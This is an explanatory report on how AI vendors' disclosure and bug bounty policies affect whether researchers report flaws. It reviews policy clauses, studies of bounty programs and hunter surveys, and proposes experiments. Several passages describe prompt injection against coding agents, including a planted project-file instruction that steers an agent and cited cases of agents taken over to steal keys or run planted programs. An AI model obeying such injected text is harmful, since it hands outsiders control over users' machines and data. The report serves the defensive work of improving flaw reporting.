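# How the Wording of Disclosure Policies Affects Whether Researchers Report Flaws in AI Systems

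## What a disclosure policy is and how it bears on the decision to report

A disclosure policy is a vendor's published set of rules for outsiders who test its systems and report the flaws they find. These policies began with ordinary software, and AI labs and companies that build tools on their models now publish them too, though many do not. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found no reporting channel at 36% of the 264 AI vendors they examined. A researcher learns from a policy which systems she may test, which problems the vendor wants to hear about, where to send a report, whether the vendor pays, and how it will treat her if she follows the rules. She often reads the policy before she has any contact with the vendor, so a clause that looks threatening or is merely unclear can deter her from reporting.

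Take a researcher who is trying out a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on the programmer's machine. She notices that a sentence planted in a project file can steer it. The agent treats the sentence as an instruction and carries it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection: text in a model's input makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. Anyone who slipped such a file into a shared project might direct the agents of the people who opened it. Before she reports this, she needs several answers from the vendor's pages:

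- Does the vendor want to hear about this, or does it hold users responsible for the files they open?
- Which team or platform takes the report?
- Has she already broken a rule by testing, and may she test further to prove her point?
- What proof must she supply, and how reliably must the attack work?
- Does the vendor pay, and how soon does it reply?
- When may she tell other people, including other vendors whose agents may have the same problem?
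- Will the vendor promise not to sue her or close her account?

Reporters can wait months for an answer. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, documents one such case. Tenable first wrote to GitHub on July 9, 2025 about an injection problem in GitHub's coding assistant. GitHub replied that it required reports through HackerOne, a platform that hosts disclosure programs, and Tenable answered that it could not use HackerOne. On August 6, Tenable noticed that the assistant's code had become public, with a file that directed reporters to Microsoft, GitHub's parent company. Microsoft opened a case the same day. On October 3, it replied that it did not consider the behavior a security vulnerability, because the code editor already has a setting meant to contain untrusted folders. Tenable caused part of the delay, since it did not read Microsoft's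 requests for screenshots or video in a web portal until early September. But a clearer disclosure page could have saved most of the first month, and if it had included a sentence about malicious project files, Tenable could have known on the first day what answer to expect.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

A *flaw* is any condition or behavior of an AI system that makes it possible to violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not anyone has written that policy down. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone break a security property, for instance by reading another user's data. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an *incident* is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, makes the same distinction between potential dangers and actual harms in *Defining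 AI incidents and related terms*.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw, a hazard and an incident much as above, but treats "vulnerability" as the security profession's word for what safety engineers call a "hazard". Government guidance is closer to the narrow sense of "vulnerability". *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, describes a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration.

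The choice of word matters to the researcher with the planted sentence. If the agent obeys a stranger's text, she has found a flaw by any definition. If it obeys by sending the programmer's passwords to the stranger, she has also found a vulnerability. That vulnerability remains a hazard until somebody loses passwords through it, which would be an incident. If the sentence only makes the agent write rude comments into the code, that is still a flaw, but few security teams would call it a vulnerability. It is similarly unclear whether the word covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards should block. When a policy invites reports of "vulnerabilities" without defining the word, she has to guess which of these the vendor means.

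### Contacts, programs and contracts

At a minimum, a vendor can publish a security contact, which is an address and perhaps a few lines of text. Many websites keep it in a file named security.txt, which people and programs can read. Anthropic's file contains a link to a reporting form, an expiry date, a preferred language, and links to the company's disclosure policy and job openings. If a vendor publishes a contact but no policy, researchers know where to send a report but not what will happen after they send it.

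A vulnerability disclosure program accepts reports under stated rules without paying for them. A bug bounty program pays for valid ones. Anthropic has run both on HackerOne, but Anthropic has closed the unpaid program to new reports and now directs everyone to the bounty. (The abbreviation VDP causes some confusion here. CISA uses it for the policy, while Piao and colleagues use it for the unpaid program.)

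Usage terms are the contract that every user of a service accepts. They apply to a researcher from the day she opens an account, perhaps long before she thinks of reporting a flaw. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "bypassing any protective measures or safety mitigations", and testing a safeguard may mean bypassing it. OpenAI also pays for some reports about misbehaving agents, so it can invite a test in one document and appear to forbid it in another. The terms of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage finding and disclosing vulnerabilities, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025).

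Even a single vendor's disclosure policies can differ. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), on the company's website, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", which could well include planting a sentence to see whether an agent obeys it. The bounty rules that Anthropic posted on HackerOne on May 7, 2026 lack this phrase and discuss Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Both documents exclude jailbreaks from the main program and say to report them by email, but they give different addresses. A researcher who reads only the website might conclude that nobody wants her report, while one who reads only the HackerOne page would probably send it.

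### The parts of a policy

Most full policies have roughly the same parts, though the headings vary. The table pairs each part with an example clause, invented for an imaginary vendor of a coding agent.

| Part | What it settles | Invented sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Who may take part | "Anyone may report, unless sanctions law forbids us to deal with them." |
| Scope, systems | What she may test | "You may test the desktop agent and the command-line agent, but not our billing site." |
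| Scope, flaws | Which findings count | "We accept prompt injection that makes the agent act without the user's approval. We do not accept jailbreaks." |
| Testing rules | How she may test | "Use only your own account and files. Stop once you have shown that the flaw exists." |
| Submission | Where to send a report and what to put in it | "Use the form below. Give the version, your exact input, and how many of ten attempts worked." |
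| Response | When the vendor answers | "We reply within three working days and decide within thirty." |
| Rewards | Whether and how much the vendor pays | "We pay $200 to $5,000, depending on the harm an attacker could do." |
| Publication | When she may tell others | "You may publish when we release a fix, or after 90 days if we have not." |
| Safe harbor | What happens to her | "If you follow these rules in good faith, we will not sue you or suspend your account." |
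| Changes | Which version applies | "The version in force on the day you report governs your report." |

The effect of a disclosure policy depends heavily on small words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between researchers and vendors, offers sample wording in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*. Under the templates, reporters MUST comply with the law, SHOULD make a good-faith effort to work with the vendor before they publish, and MAY test to detect a vulnerability. A researcher who publishes early under this wording has only disregarded a request, but if the clause on publication said MUST, she might have broken the policy and, depending on the rest of the text, lost its protection.

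Anthropic's rules of May 2026 contain nearly every part in the table. In them, the company wrote that it was already reworking the prompt Claude Code uses to ask permission to run a command. It still welcomed reports of ways around that prompt, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the rework was going to fix them, and it pays only for the first report of a given problem. It added that when a user lets the agent edit files without asking, and other software then runs those files, the user is responsible and Claude Code has no vulnerability. A researcher whose planted sentence got around the permission prompt would know from this to expect little or no money. The note might discourage her, but unlike a vaguer policy, it would also spare her a day's work on a report with little chance of success.

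### Four choices: look, test, report, publish

A vendor learns of a researcher only when she contacts the vendor. Before that, she has to decide to look at the product and then to test it, and a disclosure policy can discourage her at either step or later.

A researcher first decides whether to look for flaws at all. If a vendor's usage terms bar independent study, or if the vendor has no disclosure policy, she may study another vendor's product instead. If she does look and notices something odd, she has to decide whether to test it, and policy clauses can conflict on how much testing is appropriate. OpenAI (2026) accepts prompt injection against its agents in a bounty program for safety problems only if the attack works at least half the time, which takes more than one attempt to establish. Yet many policies, including Anthropic's, ask researchers to exploit a flaw no further than they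 must to prove that it exists, so a careful researcher may be unsure how many attempts she is allowed.

A researcher who has confirmed a flaw chooses whether to report it, and silence is not the only alternative. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists four options when a vendor is known to retaliate or threaten lawsuits: publish alone, perhaps anonymously; bring in a coordinator as a neutral party; have a coordinator pass the report on without her name; or report anonymously herself. Harsh policy wording may therefore change how a flaw comes to light without keeping it secret.

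Finally, a policy may set terms for publication. Anthropic asks researchers to tell no third party until it has confirmed in writing that they may. An academic whose career depends on publishing may decide not to start the research because of that clause. HackerOne's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises most unpaid programs to state their position on publication, since researchers may otherwise turn to riskier channels such as email or social media.

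Researchers drop out at different points along this path. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the US and UK about 130 projects and incidents that involved legal risk. A summary of that work, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), describes researchers who avoided whole areas of research, abandoned projects, or kept their findings to themselves. All 36 interviewees had run into legal risk, so the interviews establish that this happens but can't be used to estimate how often. Vendors would also struggle to find out, because no count of reports includes researchers who never looked for flaws.

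### A simple model of the decision to report

The following model is an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. It concerns a researcher who has already found and confirmed a flaw, so the time she spent on finding it is gone whatever she does next. She reports when

*pR + V > c + qL*

where, in the example,

- *p* is the chance that the vendor accepts the report: 0.3
- *R* is the reward for an accepted report: $2,000
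- *V* is whatever else she gains by reporting, such as experience or reputation: $200
- *c* is the cost of reporting, mostly her time: $500
- *q* is the chance that reporting brings legal trouble: 1%
- *L* is what that trouble would cost her: $50,000

The left side comes to 0.3 × $2,000 + $200 = $800. The right side comes to $500 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $1,000. Reporting would leave her $200 worse off on average, so she stays silent.

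Suppose a credible safe harbor cuts *q* to 0.2%. The expected legal cost falls from $500 to $100, the right side falls to $600, and she now gains $200 by reporting. If the vendor instead keeps the legal clause as it is and widens the policy's scope, so that *p* rises to 0.5, the left side becomes $1,200 against $1,000, and she also gains $200. She breaks even at a *q* of 0.6% or a *p* of 0.4.

Each part of a policy mainly affects one of these quantities: scope affects *p*, the reward table affects *R*, credit and permission to publish affect *V*, the reporting form affects *c*, and safe harbor affects *q*. In the example, each percentage point of legal risk costs her $500 and each percentage point of acceptance is worth $20, so a vendor would have to raise *p* by 25 points to offset a one-point increase in *q*. That ratio is *L* divided by *R*, so it depends entirely on the invented figures.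 Still, legal trouble is probably rare and expensive for most researchers, and where it is, small changes in how likely they think it is will matter a good deal.

Actual rewards can be far below $2,000. The researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to take over AI agents from three companies and steal access keys. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic paid him $100 and GitHub paid him $500. Google did not disclose its payment. If *R* in the example were $500, the researcher would be $300 short even if acceptance were certain. Guan still reported the flaws, so presumably his other benefits were larger than in the example, or his costs and legal worries were smaller.

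The same calculation applies to the decision to look for flaws. On this model, a researcher who expects not to report what she finds has no reason to search. If she expects to gain $200 from a report, and one search in ten finds something to report, then a search is worth $20 to her on average.

The model leaves out several influences on the decision, including duty, anger and attitude to risk. Some of the researchers whom Pisaniello and colleagues describe felt a duty to report despite the legal risk, even when they had found the flaw by accident. One could count duty as part of *V*, but then *V* could explain any decision and the model would predict nothing. A researcher whom a vendor has ignored for two months may publish out of irritation, even though doing so harms her. The model also treats a 1% chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $500, but a graduate student with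 no savings is unlikely to see these as equal.

The model assumes that the researcher has read the policy and formed some view of *p* and *q*. Its most serious omission may be researchers who don't know about the policy, since a better safe harbor can't influence someone who has never seen it. Longpre and colleagues, who compared 12 reporting systems and consulted people who use them, found that many AI flaw researchers did not know of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, or did not know which one applied to their case.

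### Wording, conduct and law

A researcher may not report a flaw because of the wording of the vendor's disclosure policy, the vendor's behavior, or the underlying law. These causes are easy to confuse, and they need different remedies.

A company's conduct can differ widely from the wording of its policy, as happened with Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The security firm Mindgard reported that on Windows the editor would run a malicious program planted in a project folder. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor said that problems that depend on malicious content already in the user's project generally fall outside its bounty program. Researchers can plan around a scope rule like this. Cursor also admitted that it had been slow to reply to the researcher, which is a matter of conduct. In August 2026 it announced that it had changed the editor so that the planted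 program no longer runs.

A second Cursor case went similarly. Manifold Security reported on July 20 that a project could make Cursor's command-line agent run commands before the user had said whether to trust the project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor shipped a fix three days later, closed the report as "informative", meaning it had no security impact, and published no advisory. In the model's terms, a researcher who relied on the policy's wording would have put *p* close to zero in both cases, and would have been about right with respect to rewards. But both problems led to changes in the product, so a researcher who mainly wants users to be safe has much more reason to report to such a company than one who needs the money or the credit.

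A company's past conduct also matters when its policy leaves room for discretion. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow its rules. How much this protects researchers depends on how the company uses that discretion, which they can judge only from what has happened to others.

The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who obtain information from a computer, or damage one, without authorization, as the US Department of Justice explains in its guidance on disclosure programs. A vendor can authorize research on its own systems, so the wording of its policy has legal force. In CISA's sample clause, the supplier declares the research authorized, undertakes not to pursue or recommend legal action, and promises to make the authorization known if somebody else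 sues. The US government's registry for .gov domains makes the same promises in its own *Vulnerability disclosure policy*. Neither text can stop a third party from suing, which matters for research on a coding agent that accesses other companies' services.

Pisaniello and colleagues report that the researchers in Park and Thomas's study mentioned contract law most often by a wide margin, ahead of anti-hacking law, because essential research so often risks breaking the terms of service of the system under study. Vendors have far more control over that risk, since they can't amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but do write their own usage terms and could add an exception for good-faith research.

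## What studies of bug bounty rules and bug hunters show

Most of the evidence on whether rewriting a clause in a disclosure policy would bring in more reports comes from bug bounty programs for ordinary software. Some researchers have compared the rules of many programs with the number of bugs each one fixed. Others have asked bug hunters what attracts them to a program and what puts them off. With either approach, it is hard to separate the effect of a clause from the effect of the kind of company that writes it.

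### The rules of 111 programs

Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, studied the rules that 111 organizations had posted on HackerOne by January 2016. They sorted the statements in these rules into twelve categories, such as scope, prohibited actions and legal clauses. For 77 of the programs, they could also download a dated history of rule changes and fixed bugs. They used this history to calculate how many bugs each program had resolved per year since its last major rule change, so that each rate covered a single set of rules.

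They looked closely at three clauses. A duplicate-report clause states whether a researcher can still earn a reward for a bug that somebody else reported first. A legal clause tells researchers when the company may, or may not, sue them. A public disclosure clause sets terms for publishing a bug. Programs with any of these clauses resolved far more bugs than programs without it:

| Clause | Programs with it (of 77) | Bugs resolved per year, with the clause | Bugs resolved per year, without it |
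|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate reports | 35 | 117 | 29 |
| Legal action | 17 | 134 | 50 |
| Public disclosure | 38 | 102 | 36 |

Long rules went with more bugs too. Programs with over 750 words of rules resolved 189 bugs a year on average, while those with 250 to 500 words resolved 36. (The very shortest rules, under 250 words, did slightly better than that, at 49.)

The rules alone probably don't explain gaps this large. It would be surprising if a sentence about duplicates quadrupled the number of bugs a company fixes. Popular websites with big budgets probably attract more hunters and also have more staff to write rules, so a fair comparison has to account for these differences.

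### What the regression found

Laszka and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the number of bugs a program had resolved varied with the length of its rules and the presence of particular statements, taking each of these features separately while holding the others constant. They also controlled for the average bounty, the age of the program and the popularity of the organization's website, which they used as a rough measure of its complexity. The regression covers only 54 programs because some did not disclose their average bounty.

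The table gives the main estimates from the full model. The standard error shows how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample of programs to another. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Feature of the rules | Extra bugs resolved | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure clause | 60.4 | 24.5 | 12 to 108 |
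| Duplicate-report clause | 47.4 | 22.1 | 4 to 91 |
| Source code available | 45.6 | 27.0 | −7 to 99 |
| Legal clause | 23.0 | 27.4 | −31 to 77 |
| Separate site for testing | 1.1 | 40.7 | −79 to 81 |
| Request to use test accounts | 1.0 | 26.8 | −51 to 53 |
| Each additional 100 words | 1 | 5 | −9 to 11 |

The full model accounts for 57% of the variation in bugs resolved among these programs (R-squared = 0.57). That is a fairly good fit, although part of it is due to chance, because the model uses ten features to fit 54 programs.

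For the legal clause, the interval is 23.0 ± 1.96 × 27.4, or roughly −31 to 77. If the model is right, the data count against a legal clause that reduces a program's bug count by 50 or raises it by 100, but they are compatible with no effect, a moderate loss, or a gain as large as the estimate for public disclosure. The study therefore doesn't show that legal clauses don't matter. It also doesn't show that they matter less than disclosure clauses, because the two estimates differ by 37 bugs and the standard error of that difference is also about 37 if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

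The estimate is so imprecise partly because legal clauses were rare and seldom appeared alone. Of the 17 programs that had one, 16 also had a duplicate-report clause, a disclosure clause or both, so there was little data to separate their effects. If the true effect were 23 bugs, a study would need about 290 similar programs for a 50% chance of an interval that excludes zero, and about 600 for an 80% chance. Repeating the analysis on AI companies would therefore be difficult, since even the sample of vendors that Piao and colleagues examined would be too small.

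The legal estimate also combines companies that promised not to sue with companies that warned when they would sue, since both counted as having a legal clause. If promises encourage researchers and warnings deter them, the two effects would partly cancel out, and the average would be a poor measure of either. The regression is therefore weak evidence on safe harbor in particular.

When Laszka and colleagues modeled the number of bugs using only the length of a program's rules, each extra word went with 0.18 more bugs. The figure fell to 0.09 once they controlled for bounty, age and website popularity, and to 0.01 when they added the clauses and other statements. Longer rules seem to have gone with more bugs because they belonged to popular, well-paying programs and contained particular statements. A vendor therefore has no reason to expect more reports just from making its rules longer.

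Readability showed no clear relationship with bugs resolved either. Each set of rules received a Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on word and sentence length and is higher for easier text. The average was 39.6, a level that calls for some college education. In a version of the regression without the clauses, each extra point of readability went with 0.51 fewer bugs, with a standard error of 0.79. The interval of about −2.1 to 1.0 means that a 20-point improvement in readability could go with anything from 41 fewer bugs to 21 more. The formula also doesn't measure ambiguity. "We accept serious vulnerabilities" is short and easy to read, but a researcher couldn't tell from it whether a jailbreak qualifies.

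### Whether the rules caused the difference

One plausible explanation for these results is that clear rules attract researchers or help them find and report more. A hunter who knows how a company treats duplicates can judge her chances before she starts. In the model of the previous section, a better estimate of *p*, the chance of acceptance, would help her avoid wasted work. But the same numbers could arise in at least four other ways.

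Receiving more reports may lead a company to write more rules. A company that receives three reports a year has little need for a policy on duplicates, but one that has just heard about the same bug from five people who all expect payment will soon write one. The regression controls for the age of a program, but two programs of the same age can have handled very different numbers of reports. The problem is worse because the regression counts bugs over each program's whole history, which must include some reported before the clauses were written. The paper also tries counting only bugs since the last major rule change. The effects pointed in the same direction, but the paper describes that dataset as too small for a robust analysis.

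Broad programs may need more rules and also contain more bugs. Walshe, in *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, examined the scope lists of 205 HackerOne programs and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.47 between the number of products in scope and the number of reports. In a simple linear model, each additional product was associated with about 16 more reports, though the model explained only 23% of the variation. Laszka and colleagues had no direct measure of scope and acknowledged that longer rules might simply reflect a larger scope.

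Companies may also choose their clauses for reasons connected with how many bugs they have. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper on the economics of bounties, models a firm deciding whether to offer a safe harbor. The promise makes testing safer for honest researchers, but it may also reduce the legal risk to attackers. When it gives attackers much of the same protection, the firm in the model gains from it only if the firm is sufficiently bad at finding its own vulnerabilities compared with outsiders. If real firms behave like this, some of those that adopt a safe harbor will have unusually many bugs left for outsiders to find. They would then receive more reports than other firms even if no researcher read the clause.

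Finally, "bugs resolved" depends on the company as well as the researchers. A bug counts only after someone has reported it, the company has accepted it, and its engineers have fixed it. A well-staffed program could therefore resolve more bugs than a neglected one from the same number of reports. Clear rules could also raise the count without making anyone more willing to report bugs, by reducing invalid reports, which made up 35% to 55% of the total on different platforms.

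In a simple comparison, programs that asked hunters to use test accounts resolved 133 bugs a year, against 40 for the rest. In the full regression, the estimated effect of that request was one bug. The two analyses use different samples and counting periods, but most of the gap in the simple comparison probably came from other features of the programs that made the request. The estimates for the disclosure and duplicate clauses might also shrink if one could control for scope and staffing.

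The two clauses with the clearest estimates often contain bad news for hunters, which is also odd if the clauses themselves cause more reports. Under Dropbox's duplicate-report clause, which was typical, the company rewarded only the first person to report a flaw. HackerOne's own guidelines at the time let researchers publish 180 days after a report, so a company that wrote its own disclosure clause was often asking for more restraint. Hunters may prefer an unwelcome rule to no rule, but a simpler explanation is that experienced programs write such clauses and also receive more reports. Walshe concludes that nobody can determine what any one component of a policy contributes without causal analysis, and this seems right for the 2016 data.

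Those data are also old. In April 2022, Walshe found that HackerOne policies averaged 964 words, double the 2016 average of 481. A clause that set a careful company apart in 2016 may be standard now, and if so, researchers would learn less about a company from it.

### What bug hunters say they want

Surveys can reveal motives that program records leave out. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list everything that influenced their work, then condensed the answers into 54 factors in four groups. In another survey, 159 hunters rated each factor on a seven-point scale. The researchers then interviewed 24 people about the reasons for their answers.

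They did not average the ratings, because an average assumes that the step from "moderately" to "very" important is the same size as the step from "very" to "extremely". Instead they used only the order in which each person placed the factors. If a hunter rated scope above reward, that counted as a win for scope. From all such pairs they calculated a score for each factor with a Bradley-Terry model, a method that also suits the ranking of chess players from their results. If two factors have scores *a* and *b*, the model puts the chance that a hunter prefers the first at

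*a / (a + b)*

The scores in each group add up to 1, so one can compare them only within a column of this table:

| Choosing a program | Challenges | Benefits | Useful platform features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 0.156 | Poor responsiveness 0.130 | Money 0.191 | Easy payment 0.156 |
| Reward 0.120 | Dissatisfaction with responses 0.120 | Learning 0.170 | Easy reporting 0.142 |
| Table of bounties 0.117 | Unclear scope 0.082 | Enjoyment 0.140 | Viewing disclosed bugs 0.137 |
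| Familiar technology 0.113 | Poor platform support 0.079 | Legal safe harbor 0.118 | Private invitations 0.107 |
| Legal safe harbor 0.098 | Duplicates 0.078 | Flexibility 0.095 | Program directory 0.068 |
| Program's reputation 0.086 | Products outside expertise 0.068 | Career 0.091 | Standardized rules 0.063 |
| Chance to learn 0.064 | Products too secure 0.064 | Community 0.071 | Community 0.057 |
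| Private or public program 0.048 | Stress and uncertainty 0.062 | Altruism 0.062 | Platform rewards 0.054 |
| Familiar company 0.047 | Menial work 0.050 | Reputation 0.048 | Mediation 0.051 |
| Number of rival hunters and reports 0.047 | Boredom 0.050 | Non-monetary rewards 0.013 | Managed disclosure 0.050 |
| Career opportunities 0.027 | Unrepresentative reputation points 0.047 | | Learning resources 0.047 |
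| Public disclosure allowed 0.027 | Difficult managers 0.044 | | Reputation system 0.043 |
| Program's age 0.023 | Lack of time 0.043 | | Sorting of reports by the platform 0.023 |
| Business domain 0.021 | Limits on disclosure 0.041 | | |
| Country 0.006 | Legal threats 0.028 | | |
| | Language or communication 0.014 | | |

Scope has the highest score among the reasons for choosing a program, but its lead over reward is small. The formula gives 0.156 / (0.156 + 0.120) = 0.57, so a hunter would put scope above reward in 57% of comparisons. The difference between poor responsiveness and legal threats is much larger. About four hunters in five would call slow or missing replies the greater challenge (0.130 / (0.130 + 0.028) = 0.82). These percentages describe how often hunters would rank one factor above another, not by how much, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

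The interviews help explain why scope comes first. Fifteen of the 24 hunters preferred a large scope, mostly because more products should contain more bugs. Ten recalled frustrating experiences with scopes that were vague or out of date. Two said they might not report a potential bug, to avoid an argument about whether it was in scope. This is the study's most direct evidence that wording can stop someone from reporting a problem they have already found, though it comes from only two people. Another hunter admitted to sometimes forgetting to read the whole scope and then submitting bugs outside it.

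The regression by Laszka and colleagues omits responsiveness and scope, the factors at the top of the first two columns. If companies that answer quickly also write fuller rules, as seems likely, the regression attributes some of the effect of quick answers to the clauses.

The two studies' findings on publication also appear to conflict. The disclosure clause had the largest estimate in the regression, but hunters rated permission to publish near the bottom of their reasons for choosing a program. By the formula, they would rank safe harbor above permission to publish 78% of the time. Hunters may misjudge their own motives. But they also gave a high score to platforms that let them read other people's disclosed bugs, and ten interviewees said such reports helped them evaluate a program. A company that permits disclosure might therefore attract hunters through the published reports, even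 if few choose it for the clause itself.

### Safe harbor and the people whom surveys miss

Hunters ranked safe harbor fifth of 15 factors in choosing a program (score 0.098) and fourth of ten benefits, but they ranked legal threats fifteenth of 16 challenges (score 0.028). These rankings seem inconsistent at first, because safe harbor is meant to protect hunters from legal threats.

Legal threats may score low in the survey because hunters deal with legal risk when they choose a program. Sixteen interviewees called programs without a safe harbor risky, and six said they would not consider one. Four others avoided only companies with a history of suing hunters. Hunters who work only where they feel safe will rarely meet a legal threat, so when a survey asks about their daily problems, they think of unanswered emails. If so, the low score is partly a result of safe harbor, and it would be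 wrong to infer that companies could drop safe harbor with little harm.

The scores are also relative, so a serious challenge can still lose most comparisons if it is rare, and one interviewee said legal threats are rare. Others thought the law where they lived already protected them, or assumed that every HackerOne program included a safe harbor. Only four of the 56 people in the listing survey mentioned safe harbor as a factor in choosing programs. Akgul and colleagues suggest that hunters may not notice safe harbor much until it is absent.

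A more serious problem is who answered the survey. Most of the 159 respondents probably came from a list of 586 people who had a public bug report on the bug bounty platforms HackerOne or Bugcrowd in the first half of 2020. That list could not have included anyone whom legal risk had kept out of bug hunting. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge this survivor bias but doubt that anyone could avoid it, since there is no obvious way to recruit people who are interested in bug hunting but don't do it.

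An invented example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to test a product, and fear of the law keeps 300 of them away. Of the 700 who take part, 14 say legal threats are their biggest problem, so a survey of participants would report 2%. Among all 1,000 people, the law is the biggest obstacle for 314, or 31%. Surveying more participants would not bring the two figures closer. The interviews by Park and Thomas have the opposite bias, since everyone they spoke to had run into legal risk. The two studies can therefore disagree about how much legal risk matters without either being wrong about the people it covered.

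The same caution applies to AI flaws, because these hunters answered in 2019 and 2020, when few of them could have been testing language models. Their complaints about unclear scope probably apply even more to AI products, since vendors disagree about whether a jailbreak or a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. Their indifference to publication may not apply at all, because many people who study AI flaws are academics who need to publish, whereas only 19 of the 159 hunters had a graduate or professional degree.

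### A change of rules at Google

Studying the same program before and after a rule change avoids some of these problems, because the company, its products and its reputation stay largely the same. Wang, Banchio and colleagues studied such a change at Google in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. The study concerned rewards, but its method would also suit a change to the wording of a promise or a scope rule.

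The authors compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Google received 12.9 more bugs a month after the change, an increase of about 37%, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 22.0. Because the increase could have had other causes, they also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024. They estimated a jump of 10.1 bugs, but the interval of −8.0 to 28.2 is too wide to establish that the rewards raised the total. The evidence was stronger for the most sensitive systems, where Google received three more bugs a month, with a statistically significant jump of 2.3 at the time of the change.

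Wang and colleagues also checked two other Google programs whose rewards had not changed. Those programs saw no significant increase in high-value bugs, which makes it less likely that a general trend explains the result. For example, if a hypothetical vendor adds a safe harbor and its reports rise from 40 to 50 a month, while reports to similar programs that changed nothing rise from 40 to 47, the best estimate is that the safe harbor brought in three extra reports a month rather than ten.

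The Google study also suggests that the effect of wording would be hard to detect. The program received about 35 bugs a month before the change, and the interval for the increase extends nine bugs to either side of the estimate. An edit that raised reports by less than a quarter could easily have gone unnoticed, even in one of the world's largest bounty programs. Few people would expect revising a sentence to raise reports as much as tripling the reward.

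The effect of a policy's wording is even harder to measure in new programs. Walshe found that reports arrive at up to 12.55 times the long-term rate just after a launch, and that the rate stays high for about 120 days. A vendor that rewrites its policy when it opens a bounty program will therefore see a surge and then a decline, whatever the policy contains. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly because AI tools later changed the number and quality of reports. Anyone who studies a rule change now has to separate its effect from that of hunters' new tools.

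### An experiment that would isolate wording

An experimenter could isolate the effect of wording by assigning different wordings at random and keeping everything else the same. The companies or researchers given each version would then have, on average, the same experience, budgets and skill, which would address the main weakness of the HackerOne comparison. To address survivor bias, the experimenter would also have to recruit people before they decide whether to hunt for bugs, and make sure each has something to report.

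One could do this with the coding agent from the earlier example. The experimenter recruits working bug hunters along with academics and software engineers who have never reported a flaw. Each person completes an ordinary programming task with a test copy of the agent, on a machine that holds no real user's data. The experimenter has planted a flaw that almost everyone will notice: the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a project file. She then gives each participant a link to the vendor's disclosure policy in one of four versions, chosen at random:

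| | Scope says only "security vulnerabilities" | Scope names malicious project files |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor "may decline" to take legal action | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Vendor "will not" take legal action | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The reward, the form and the promised response time are the same in all four. The experimenter records who opens the policy, who starts a report and who sends one. Because she knows that everyone saw the flaw, she can count the participants who don't report it, which vendors can't do from their records. She can also ask those participants why they didn't.

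The size of such a study is manageable. If 50% of participants report under the vague legal wording and 60% would report under the clear wording, the experimenter needs about 390 people for each wording, or 780 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same 780 people can be used to compare the scopes, because half of each legal group sees each scope. The experimenter could also look for an interaction, such as whether a clear safe harbor helps only those who know that their flaw is in scope, but would need more people to measure it well.

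Some participants won't open the policy, so the effect of its wording will be smaller across the whole group than among those who read it. If clear wording raises reporting by ten percentage points among readers, and only 30% of participants read the policy, the effect on the whole group will be three points. A vendor would want both figures. The first indicates whether the clause is well written, and the second how much reporting would rise if the vendor published the clause without promoting it to researchers.

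A vendor should not leave half of the participants in the experiment exposed to legal action for the sake of research. The experimenter and the vendor should therefore agree to protect all participants equally and vary only what the policy tells them. This would also separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the vendor's conduct. Participants would have to consent without knowing the exact purpose of the study, which the experimenter would explain afterwards.

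The experiment's main weakness is its lack of realism. People who agree to take part in a study may assume that nobody will sue them, whatever the policy contains, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of a safe harbor. It should measure the effect of scope more accurately, because there the participants' main worry is wasted effort.

A field trial would complement it. A platform such as HackerOne could ask a few hundred established programs to adopt a revised clause, each in a randomly assigned month. Programs that had not yet adopted it would serve as the comparison. The platform should leave out any program in its first 120 days and ask the others not to change their rewards or scope during the trial. It should count distinct valid flaws as well as reports, since AI tools have made it easy to send bad reports.

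The platform would also have to track where the additional reports come from. Hunters have limited time, and 22 of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed described a community that shares information. If a clearer policy at one company draws hunters away from another, comparing the two would overstate the policy's effect, because reports to the second company would fall as reports to the first rose. The platform could use the total across all the programs to tell whether the new wording had led to more reports or had only moved them.

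## Scope: which AI flaws a policy accepts

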